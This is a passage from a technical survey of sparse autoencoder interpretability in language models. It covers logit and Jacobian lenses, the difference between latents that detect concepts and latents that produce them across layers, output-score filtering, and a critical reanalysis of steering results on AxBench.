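The logit lens leaves out the later layers. To account for them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computed the Jacobian from each layer to the last one and averaged it over a thousand prompts, over token positions, and over effects on the current and all later tokens. The Jacobian lens multiplies a vector by this average before unembedding it. The logit lens is the special case where the average Jacobian is the identity.

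They found that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, as expected from the formula for $J$, and diverge earlier, where the Jacobian lens gives readable tokens at depths where the logit lens does not. In roughly the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens is mostly noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, puts its informative range at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Averaging over prompts also hides any effect that depends on the context. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is biased toward certain tokens and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

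### What an SAE has reason to learn

This mechanism explains how $d$ and $J\,d$ can point to different words, or how $J\,d$ can be nearly zero, but not why an SAE would learn so many directions of this kind. One explanation is that the training objective rewards only sparse reconstruction, so latents align with the directions in which activations vary most.

Gurnee and colleagues have the most direct evidence on how much of that variation could make the model say anything. They recorded the residual vector after "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts to get a vector for each one. They then split each vector into its best approximation from 16 Jacobian-lens directions, each of which tends to make the model say one particular token, and a remainder. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

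To test both parts, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Just before the answer, they replaced the chosen sport's vector in the stream with another sport's. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the lens part brought the new sport into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The remainder's effect disappeared when they held the lens directions at their normal values in all layers, because it had worked by causing later layers to write the lens part.

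So about 93% of this model's representation of a concept seems to do almost nothing to make the model name it. An SAE that reconstructs activations well has to cover that 93%. But the test used averaged concept vectors in a much larger model, not SAE latents. It also favored the lens part, because the lens is defined as a set of directions for saying tokens. The remainder may well matter for other things. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model still speaks fluently and parses its input when they suppress the lens part.

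### Latents that the unembedding barely reads

A more specific version of this explanation is that some decoder directions lie in a subspace to which the unembedding barely responds. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found such latents while studying dense latents, which they define as active on more than 10% of tokens. At layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, the last layer, they took the ten directions to which the unembedding responds least and measured the fraction of each latent's encoder direction that lay in their span. This fraction was less than a fifth for 99.6% of latents. Three quarters of the exceptions were dense, and these dense exceptions made up 40% of all dense latents in that SAE.

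The logit lens is useless on these latents because it lists mostly tokens that were rare in training. The latents can still affect the output indirectly, through the final normalisation, which divides the residual vector by its length. A large component in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks every other component. All the logits then move closer together, and the model becomes less certain of its next token without favoring any particular one. When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair of latents, the output did become more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they kept the normalisation fixed. Other latents in the group had hardly any effect.

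This is a real mechanism, but it can explain very few failures. It concerns 0.4% of latents at one layer, and Sun and colleagues measured the encoder direction, which is not the one that clamping adds. The other kinds of dense latent they describe are perhaps more useful for understanding steering, because they show how many things a model keeps track of that nobody would want it to say:

- Some latents, mostly before layer 10, track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence or paragraph.
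- At layer 25, 114 latents (21 of them dense) promote or suppress tokens that begin with the same letter. Latent 15287 does this for R. It clearly acts on the output, but "starts with R" is hardly a concept to steer toward.
- Some pairs in the middle layers seem to stand for whatever the current text is about. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

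The layer 12 pair is hard to label. Steering with it moved the model's text toward one or the other of the passage's topics. A language model judged the results by comparing them with activating examples. It called only 4% of them unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 71% when they came from other texts. The standard method writes a label from many texts, so it would miss an effect that is real within each one. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, so there may be other kinds.

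### From reading to writing

Another explanation is the latent's depth in the model. If early layers mostly interpret the input and late layers mostly determine the next token, then early latents will typically detect concepts and late latents will typically produce them, whatever the SAE's training objective.

The distinction between detecting a concept and producing it is older than SAEs for language models. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) pointed out that each feed-forward neuron has an input vector that responds to certain patterns in the text and an output vector that it adds to the residual stream. A latent's encoder and decoder directions play the same two roles. They multiplied each output vector by the unembedding and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly.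 The tokens almost never matched in the lower layers, but they matched a few percent of the time in the upper layers, which is far above chance. A follow-up in 2022 broke the updates of whole layers into these output vectors and found that many promote recognisable groups of words.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) later named a class of prediction neurons, whose output vectors strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens and leave the rest alone. They become common after about the middle of the model, but near the very end, neurons that suppress a set of tokens outnumber them. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) combined these findings with experiments that deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and proposed four stages: assembling words from tokens, building up features of the text, turning those features into predictions, and sharpening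 the final distribution.

Some of this evidence should be discounted, because both neuron counts rely on multiplying an output vector by the unembedding, which captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A layer 3 neuron that reliably promotes a word through layer 10 would not count as a prediction neuron. Part of the apparent shift from detecting concepts to promoting words could therefore come from the method becoming more accurate in later layers.

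The Jacobian lens is less open to this objection, and it shows a similar change. In one case from the 2026 paper on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model has to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top tokens go from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, they switch to "edly", the rest of the word that the model is copying. Measured profiles of SAE latents by layer also show a change with depth.

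Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal units affect one another on a single prompt, separate the two roles most clearly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas. Together with a group labeled "say a capital", the Texas units activated a group labeled "say Austin", which raised the probability of the word "Austin". A different unit recognizes that word when it appears in a text. These units come from transcoders, which reproduce what the feed-forward layers compute rather than the residual stream, so the result may not hold for SAEs. Still, it is consistent with the "reputation" latent and with Drechsel and Herbold's finding that latents active just before a word steer better.

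A "say Austin" unit is active on whatever precedes "Austin", which might be "is", "in" or a colon. A researcher who searches for texts about Austin will therefore find the unit that detects Austin more easily than the "say Austin" unit.

### Dictionaries trained on the output

If the explanation from training is correct, SAEs trained to preserve the model's output should have latents that steer better than those of other SAEs at the same layer. The explanation from depth does not predict this difference.

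Braun, Taylor and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs in 2024. During training, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, the rest of the model runs on it, and the loss depends on how much the output distribution changes. These SAEs needed fewer active latents per token than standard SAEs to preserve the same performance. The researchers mainly compared the SAEs on this measure, not on steering.

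*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) does include steering in its comparison of methods. Its method trains the latents at each layer to predict which latents will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. Only the last layer trains directly on the output distribution. Training starts there and moves backward, so the layer each one predicts has already been trained. The paper compares this method with reimplementations of seven others on eight small models, the largest of which is Gemma-2-2B.

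To steer toward positive sentiment, they computed each latent's average activation on positive sentences minus its average on negative ones, and added a multiple of all these differences at every layer. They chose the multiple for each method so that every method moved the next-token distribution by the same amount (a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token). They then used a classifier to rate how much the sentiment of the generated text had shifted. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, along with how much the output changed when they removed the most active latents at one layer.

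| Method | What training rewards | Shift in sentiment | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | Reconstructing one layer | 0.146 | 0.089 |
| TopK SAE | The same, with a fixed number of active latents | 0.162 | 0.112 |
| Crosscoder | Reconstructing several layers at once | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| End-to-end SAE | Preserving the output | 0.174 | 0.191 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | Predicting the next layer's latents, and the output at the last layer | 0.197 | 0.229 |

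Latents trained on outputs steer somewhat better. Compared with the TopK SAE, the fairest baseline, the end-to-end SAE is 7% better and the sparse-to-sparse method is 22% better. On Gemma-2-2B, the shift is 0.161 for the plain SAE, 0.193 for the end-to-end SAE and 0.213 for sparse-to-sparse. The effect of removing latents improves much more, which is good evidence that training on outputs produces latents that matter more to the output. However, the crosscoder has no output loss and still matches the end-to-end SAE on sentiment, so perhaps much of the gain comes from using more than one layer.

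(Kaneko and colleagues also report gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The figure for Gemma-2-2B is 0.550. As a fraction of questions, that would be a rise of 55 percentage points, which is difficult to believe for such a small change in the output. As percentage points, it would be less than one of the 163 test questions.)

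These results don't test single latents, because the steering vector combined many latents across all layers. A dictionary could do best in this comparison even if none of its latents were good to clamp individually. Output-aware training also may not fix the mismatch between labels and effects. In the invented example, deleting the "primary" latent would lower the logit for "school" by 4 right after "primary", so training an SAE to preserve the output would favor keeping that latent. The latent would still activate on "primary" and be labeled "primary", and clamping it would still produce "school".

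## How common are input and output features, and in which layers?

Arad and colleagues gave each latent an input score and an output score to test whether a latent's role depends on its depth. Both scores use the latent's 20 lens tokens.

### The input score

For each latent, they took between 20 and 100 sentences from Neuronpedia in which it was strongly active, and noted the token with the highest activation in each. With $T$ for these tokens and $\ell$ for the lens tokens, the input score is

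$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The formula treats $T$ as a set, but the published scores only make sense if a token counts once for every sentence. The "primary" latent from layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.822. A set of distinct tokens could match at most 20 lens tokens, and no fraction with a numerator of 20 or less rounds to 0.822. Since 37/45 does, this latent probably had 45 sentences, and in 37 of them its strongest activation was on a form of "primary". The "hair" latent from layer 22 has an input score of 0.

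### The output score

The output score requires running the model:

1. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record every token's probability of coming next, and its rank.
2. Run it again with the latent's activation raised by ten times the largest activation on the prompt.
3. Take the lens token with the best rank $r$, and let $p$ be its probability.
4. Compute $P$ with and without clamping, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and subtract.

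$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \qquad\qquad S_{out} = P_{clamped} - P_{normal}$$

The normal run is the same for every latent, so each latent needs only one forward pass of its own. At about six seconds per latent on one GPU, a full SAE with 16,384 latents would take about 27 hours. The input score takes almost no compute once the activations are available.

Gemma-2 has about 256,000 tokens. Suppose that "hair" normally has rank 1,000 and a probability of 0.0001, and that clamping moves it to rank 1 with a probability of 0.81:

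$$P_{normal} = \left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{256{,}000}\right) \times 0.0001 = 0.996 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0001$$

$$P_{clamped} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{256{,}000}\right) \times 0.81 \approx 0.81$$

The output score is then 0.8099. (The real "hair" latent scores 0.808.)

The weighting by rank cannot make a practical difference. If a token has probability $p$ and rank $r$, then $r$ tokens have a probability of at least $p$, so $p$ is at most $1/r$. The weighting subtracts $pr/|V|$, which is at most $1/|V|$, or about four millionths. The output score is therefore almost exactly the rise in the probability of a single token.

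This makes the output score a narrow measure. A latent that divided all the probability evenly among five forms of "hair" would score only 0.2, and tokens outside the lens list don't count at all. Clamping the "primary" latent hard makes the model write "school" over and over, but the latent's output score is 0.000005. A low score therefore means that clamping didn't produce what the lens predicted, though it may still have had a large effect. The test also steers strongly and measures only the next token, so a latent can score well even if the model would go on to write only "hair hair hair". Arad and colleagues tested separately whether a high score predicts useful steering.

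### Scores by layer

The scores come from 100 random latents in every layer of two models, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B. The latents are from Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. Results were similar in both models. In the first half of the layers, latents tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the middle layers, roughly 13 to 17 in Gemma-2-2B and 21 to 27 in Gemma-2-9B, both scores are low. In the last third, the median input score is near zero and output scores are much higher.

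These are tendencies with many exceptions. The table lists some of the Gemma-2-2B latents that Arad and colleagues give as examples. They chose these latents to illustrate the different kinds, so the table can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

| Layer | Latent | Lens tokens are mostly forms of | Input score | Output score | Text when clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6824 | "have" | 0.911 | 0.126 | Contains "been" in the wrong place |
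| 8 | 9508 | "primary" | 0.822 | 0.000005 | Repeats "school" |
| 11 | 10662 | "engineer" | 0.756 | 0 | About a pair of shoes |
| 16 | 731 | "exposure" | 0.800 | 0 | About children's breakfasts |
| 18 | 6820 | "contact" | 0.867 | 0.215 | Repeats "lenses" |
| 18 | 9085 | "activism" and "protest" | 0.023 | 0.142 | About a civil rights and peace movement |
| 19 | 10015 | "profile" | 0.023 | 0.734 | About profile pictures |
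| 22 | 8827 | "hair" | 0 | 0.808 | About a girl's hair |

The number of latents that count as output features depends on the threshold. About 60% of the sampled latents had output scores below 0.01, meaning that even strong steering raised the best lens token's probability by less than one percentage point. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore classify about 40% as output features, but it is very generous. The "activism" latent scores 14 times that, even though its steered text is fairly clumsy ("is an movement for peace movement").

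The rise in output scores with depth is probably real, but the score exaggerates it because the logit lens is least accurate for early latents. The scores by layer are good evidence that early latents rarely promote the tokens the lens assigns to them, but weaker evidence that they rarely produce anything a person could understand.

### Latents that score high on both

On a plot of input score against output score, most latents lie near one of the axes. A few are hybrids, with high scores on both. Examples suggest that hybrids are not the best latents for steering, even though they seem to both detect a concept and produce it. When Arad and colleagues clamped the "contact" latent, the model wrote about "the lenses of the lenses of the lenses". Clamping the "have" latent produced "been", "long" produced "term", "enter" produced "into", and "mission" produced "statement".

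In each case, the model wrote a word that often follows the latent's main word, as in "contact lenses" or "mission statement". This also happened with "school" after "primary", but here the output score counts "lenses" because it is 18th in the lens list for "contact". "Into" is also 18th in its list, and "term" is 16th. If Arad and colleagues had kept 15 lens tokens instead of 20, these three latents would probably have looked like ordinary input features.

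To check the pattern more widely, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose "contact" is one word in 10,000 and "lenses" is one in 100,000. By chance, the pair would occur once in a billion places. If it occurs once in a million, it is 1,000 times as common as expected by chance, and its PMI is well above zero. Arad and colleagues computed the PMI between each latent's top lens token and the token the model generated. The average was negative for latents with an output score of at least 0.1 and an input score below 0.1. It was clearly higher for latents with an input score of at least 0.1, regardless of their output score.

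The paper explains the negative average for the latents that steer best by noting that clamping them makes the model write the top lens token itself, and a word rarely follows itself in normal text. So the test separates latents that make the model write a word from latents that make it continue as if it had just read that word, and hybrids mostly belong with the second group. The sample is small, since only 100 to 200 pairs per model had a precomputed PMI, but the result fits the individual cases well.

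### Detection without the lens

The input score measures whether the tokens that activate a latent are the same as its lens tokens, not how well the latent detects something. A latent with a clear trigger scores zero if its decoder direction promotes other words. For example, the latent that promotes "war" has a clear trigger, business competition, but would probably score close to zero. The "hair" latent's score of zero means only that its strongest activations were never on one of its lens tokens, as we would expect if it were active just before the word "hair".

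Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured detection more directly. Their method uses neither lens tokens nor labels:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent, ten of them with the highest activations, from a sample of two million tokens.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten new ones of the same kind.
3. Run the model and the SAE on the new texts.
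4. Count the share that activate the latent. This is its sensitivity.

(They tried adding an automatic label to the prompt in step 2, but it made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. They blame labels that were too general or imprecise.)

They applied this to 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most had high sensitivity, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts written by GPT-4.1-mini, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Badly written texts don't seem to explain these failures. When people compared 62 of the failed texts with real activating texts, without knowing which were which, they rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable", against 83% of the real ones.

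Layer 12 is close to the layers where both of Arad and colleagues' scores are low, but the latents that Tian and colleagues tested there mostly detect their patterns well. Low input scores in the middle layers are therefore weak evidence that latents there detect nothing. However, the two studies used SAEs of different widths, and Tian and colleagues could only test the easier latents. They removed any that activated fewer than 15 times in the sample, and any that often stopped activating when the text was cut to ten tokens on either side. These filters removed 79% of latents from the widest SAEs. Sensitivity also doesn't measure false alarms, since a latent active on every token would score 1.

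Sensitivity also depends on the SAE. On the same layer, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found a related problem in TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents at each token. A latent that is barely active enough to be kept on one sentence can be dropped on a paraphrase. These failures were concentrated in rare latents, whereas Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between sensitivity and frequency. The results may differ because of the type of SAE, or because Tian and colleagues had already removed the rarest latents.

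### Classifying latents from their weights

Arad and colleagues had to run each latent to see what it promotes, which limited them to a sample. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) classified every latent in the SAEs they studied from the weights alone, which takes less compute. They studied the same Gemma-2 models, as well as Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from Llama Scope, a similar public collection. They computed two lists of tokens for each latent. The first comes from applying the logit lens to the decoder direction. The second comes from multiplying the encoder direction by the model's embedding matrix, and contains the tokens that should activate the latent.

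A list passes if it meets three conditions:

- The top ten tokens are spelled similarly.
- Their embeddings point in similar directions.
- The scores of the top 100 tokens have low entropy, meaning that a few tokens stand out from the rest.

Liu and Deng set each threshold for the decoder list at the median of one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The table gives the share of latents that pass, averaged over all layers. The last column shows how the decoder figure changes as the thresholds move from the 25th percentile to the 75th.

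| Model | Decoder list | Encoder list | Decoder list, from loose to strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% | 50.4% to 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% | 50.5% to 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% | 33.4% to 6.9% |

About a quarter of latents are classed as predicting tokens directly, but the choice of thresholds largely determines that figure. The thresholds were set using one layer, so that half of its latents meet each of the three conditions. If the conditions were unrelated, 12.5% of that layer's latents would meet all three, and if they were identical, 50% would. Because the conditions are moderately correlated, a figure of about a quarter was always likely.

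Labels from a language model that saw only the top five tokens mostly matched the classification, with an average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.83. But Liu and Deng tested it only on latents that met all three conditions or none, which are the easy cases.

The pattern across layers is much more reliable, as it hardly changes with the thresholds. In both Gemma models, the decoder pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again toward the end. The high rate in early layers seems to contradict the output scores, which are near zero there, but the results for Llama suggest an explanation. In Llama, the decoder pass rate starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer, while the encoder pass rate starts very high and is negligible after the first third of the model.

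Unlike Gemma-2, Llama-3.1-8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so in its early layers the lens tends not to return the word the model has just read. Gemma's high pass rate in early layers therefore probably comes mostly from latents that track input tokens, and its high pass rate in late layers from latents that predict output tokens. This supports Arad and colleagues' profile and extends it to a model they didn't study.

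It also suggests that their input score wouldn't work well on Llama. The score depends on finding activating tokens in the decoder's lens list, which is rarely coherent in Llama's early layers. Early latents would probably score near zero, even though the encoder list shows that many of them respond to particular tokens. An input score based on the encoder list would avoid this problem.

### The middle layers

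Arad and colleagues suggest that latents with low scores on both measures play intermediate roles. One such role might be to control attention, which moves information between token positions. Each attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from earlier positions, and takes the most information from the positions whose keys match best. Liu and Deng multiplied the decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices to see which latents would attend to which. In the Gemma models, the average match was highest in the middle layers, where the fewest latents have coherent lens tokens.

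A latent counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys would together receive more than 95% of its attention. By this definition, 39.5% of latents in Gemma-2-2B are specialists, 53.8% in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The exact figures are not very meaningful, because a latent needs to qualify in only one of several heads, and the calculation includes every latent in the SAE as a possible key, whereas at most a few hundred would be active in a real run.

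The interventions are more convincing. Liu and Deng set each of about 100 specialists per layer to zero on a text that strongly activated it, and did the same to an ordinary latent that was active on the same token and had a decoder direction of similar length. In every layer they tested, removing the specialist changed the head's attention more than removing the ordinary latent in at least 93% of pairs. The typical change was 43 to 2,161 times as large, depending on the layer. So some latents have a specific effect that neither score can detect. Clamping one of these would change which tokens the head attends to, and the resulting text would be hard to predict from the latent's label or its lens tokens.

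### Removing latents for single words

Another way to test the profile is to remove latents instead of clamping them. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with latents for single words, selecting those whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. Wherever such a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in that token's logit.

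Removing these latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing random latents did in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. The size of the effect depends heavily on depth. With the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. But over the Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B SAEs, removing an early latent disrupted later layers' own predictions 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing a late one, partly because an early latent has more layers after it.

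This is some of the clearest evidence for the profile, because every latent in the comparison has a decoder direction that points to a particular word. In early layers, this direction barely affects whether the model writes the word, but it still affects later layers, as one would expect if the latent represents the input.

Liu and Deng ran a similar test with their own latents and got apparently different results. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, removing a latent with coherent lens tokens typically changed the logit of its top lens token by 1.36, compared with 0.04 for a matched latent. The two results are probably compatible. Liu and Deng used the text that activated each latent most strongly and measured the size of the change, ignoring its direction. Cho and colleagues averaged over all the positions where a latent was active, so rises and falls could cancel out. Both studies found larger effects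 in later layers, and in Liu and Deng's test the change reaches 7.13 by layer 40.

The type of SAE seems to matter too. After removing a latent, Cho and colleagues used the logit lens at the same layer to check how far the token dropped in the ranking. With Gemma Scope on the two Gemma-2 models, the token stayed within twice its original rank for 62% to 71% of latents. With Llama Scope, the figure was 96% to 98%, which suggests that other latents carry much of the same information. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained. But they used Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, so the difference could also come from the models. Either way, a profile measured on Gemma with Gemma Scope may not hold for other models or SAEs.

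### How often the two meanings differ

None of these studies directly counts how many latents detect one thing and produce another. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its automated agent investigates one latent at a time and writes one description of what activates it and another of what it promotes. To test the first description, a language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and similar prompts that should not. To test the second, the agent intervenes on the latent in a text that activates it, and a language model judges whether the description fits the tokens whose logits rise and excludes those whose logits fall. Unlike the lens, this second test takes the later layers into account.

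They sampled latents from layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma-2-2B. Among those with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two meanings differed for 70.7%. Many of these differences may be mild. Their illustration is a latent that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", and someone who used it to steer toward cats might be fairly happy with the result. The figure also leaves out latents that the agent could not describe reliably at both ends, and a language model made most of the judgements. (A second model agreed with 87.1% of its decisions on whether a description of the effects was good enough.)

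Even so, the figure casts doubt on the usual practice of treating a label as a description of the whole latent. If it holds for latents in general, clamping a latent chosen by an accurate label has less than a one in three chance of promoting the labeled concept.

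## Does keeping only high-output-score latents make steering work?

An accurate label often fails to name what a latent promotes, so an obvious remedy is to test each latent before steering and discard the ones that fail. Arad and colleagues designed the output score for this purpose. They report that removing low-scoring latents makes SAE steering two to three times as good on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done badly. The size of the improvement depends heavily on which numbers one compares.

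### AxBench and the steering score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several steering methods on the same task. Their Concept500 dataset has 500 concepts per layer, each the Neuronpedia label of one latent. The relevant results are for layers 20 and 31 of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. For every concept, the model receives ten ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, and the method has to work the concept into the answers. The benchmark uses five of the instructions to choose a steering strength for that concept and the other five to score the method on it.

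The judge is another language model, GPT-4o-mini. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it incorporates the concept ($c$), how fluent it is ($f$) and how well it follows the instruction ($i$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/f + 1/i}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, give examples from Gemma-2-9B. With an "alcohol" latent clamped at layer 17, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The response got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for the instruction, for a score of 1.5. With a "China" latent clamped at layer 32, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its score was 0.

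These are the average scores in Wu and colleagues' comparison:

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written request to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations on examples of the concept | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes small additions to the model's weights on such examples | 0.602 | 0.580 |
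| ReFT-r1 | Learns a direction that both detects and steers, from labeled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Uses the latent with that label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in labeled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

SAEs come last, with less than a fifth of the score for prompting. Choosing a latent that detects the concept better (SAE-A) makes practically no difference. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. But SAEs also score below DiffMean, which involves little more than subtracting one average from another.

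The benchmark tests a latent and its label together. For instance, the "business competition" latent that promotes "war" would probably score close to zero. Wu and colleagues also add a caveat about the quality of the labels. The low scores could therefore mean that latents are bad at steering, that the labels don't accurately describe the effects of steering, or both.

### Filtering in open-ended text

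Arad and colleagues first tested their filter without AxBench, on the same random latents from all layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B that they had used for the layer profiles. They gave the model 50 openings, such as "She saw a" and "The legend goes that", and had it write up to 20 tokens after each. Their measure, generation success, is the average number of lens tokens per text:

$$G = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} n(s)$$

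Here $S$ is the set of texts and $n(s)$ is the number of times any of the latent's 20 lens tokens appears in text $s$. For example, the lens tokens of one latent at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B include "crime", "corruption", "violence" and "fraud". With this latent clamped, the model continued "Then the man said:" with "If I commit murder, the crime will be on my conscience." The word "crime" counts toward generation success, but "murder" counts only if it is also one of the 20 lens tokens.

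For each latent, they chose the steering factor with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity. They excluded factors that produced more than three lens tokens per text, because that many in a 20-token text usually means repetition.

Without a filter, generation success averaged 0.5 to 0.6, or about one lens token in every two texts. Removing the roughly 60% of latents with output scores below 0.01 raised the average by around 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference, but this is a weak control, because a random subset is expected to have the same average as the full set.

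Depth is a better control, because latents in late layers have higher output scores and one could simply choose a late layer instead. Arad and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only layers 16 to 25 of the smaller model and 24 to 41 of the larger one. Generation success started at about 0.8 and again reached 1.1 to 1.4, so choosing late layers accounts for perhaps a third of the improvement, and filtering by output score still helps.

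But the output score and generation success were almost certain to be strongly related, because they measure nearly the same thing. Both depend on whether clamping brings out the same 20 lens tokens, and the test's 50 openings and twelve steering factors include the prompt and the factor of 10 used to compute the output score.

The test is still somewhat informative, because high-scoring latents apparently tend to have a setting at which their words appear in readable text. This isn't guaranteed, since a latent could make the model write "hair" at a factor of 10 but produce unreadable text at every setting where "hair" appears. However, the test can't show that low-scoring latents fail to steer, because it doesn't count concepts expressed in words outside the lens list.

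The way they chose the factor makes this worse. Their examples of latents with no visible effect include the "engineer" and "exposure" latents, but the texts for both come from a factor of 0.2, the weakest of the twelve. If lens tokens never appear, the ratio of success to perplexity is zero at every factor, so the rule has no reason to prefer a stronger one. The two examples show that these latents do nothing when someone barely turns them up, which would be true of many good latents as well. (The "crime" latent needed a factor of 1.6 and the "profile" latent 4.)

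### Filtering on AxBench

AxBench's judge never sees the lens tokens, so it offers a more independent test. Arad and colleagues ran the 1,000 pairs of concept and latent for layers 20 and 31 of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and averaged the scores of the latents above each threshold:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Compared with no filter | Layer 31 | Compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
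| No filter | 0.293 | 1.00 | 0.387 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 1.11 | 0.401 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 1.27 | 0.415 | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 1.15 | 0.454 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 1.86 | 0.470 | 1.21 |

The filter alone less than doubles the score at either layer. The claimed two- to threefold improvement compares the bottom row with the scores Wu and colleagues published, 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. The bottom row is 2.9 times the published score at layer 20 and 3.4 times at layer 31, but Arad and colleagues also ran the test differently, which raised the scores before any filtering. At layer 20, the change of setup multiplied the score by 1.5 and the filter multiplied it by another 1.9. At layer 31, the setup contributed a factor of 2.8 and the filter only 1.2, so the filter explains little of the rise there.

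Arad and colleagues acknowledge that their unfiltered scores are higher than the published ones. They suggest that the cause could be a different sample of instructions, since Wu and colleagues did not release theirs, or instability in the judge. There are at least four differences in the setup:

- They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini.
- They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection, only for concepts to do with code. For text and math they used two other collections, Dolly and GSM8K. Liu and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen both describe AxBench as using AlpacaEval.
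- They chose the steering factor by lens tokens and perplexity, whereas AxBench uses the judge's ratings.
- They averaged each of the three ratings over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages.

The order of averaging sounds like a technicality, but it can matter a great deal. Suppose that a latent produces two answers. One is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The other follows the instruction fluently but lacks the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's rule, both answers score 0, and so does the latent. If one averages the ratings first, they become 1, 2 and 1, and the score is

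$$\frac{3}{1/1 + 1/2 + 1/1} = 1.2$$

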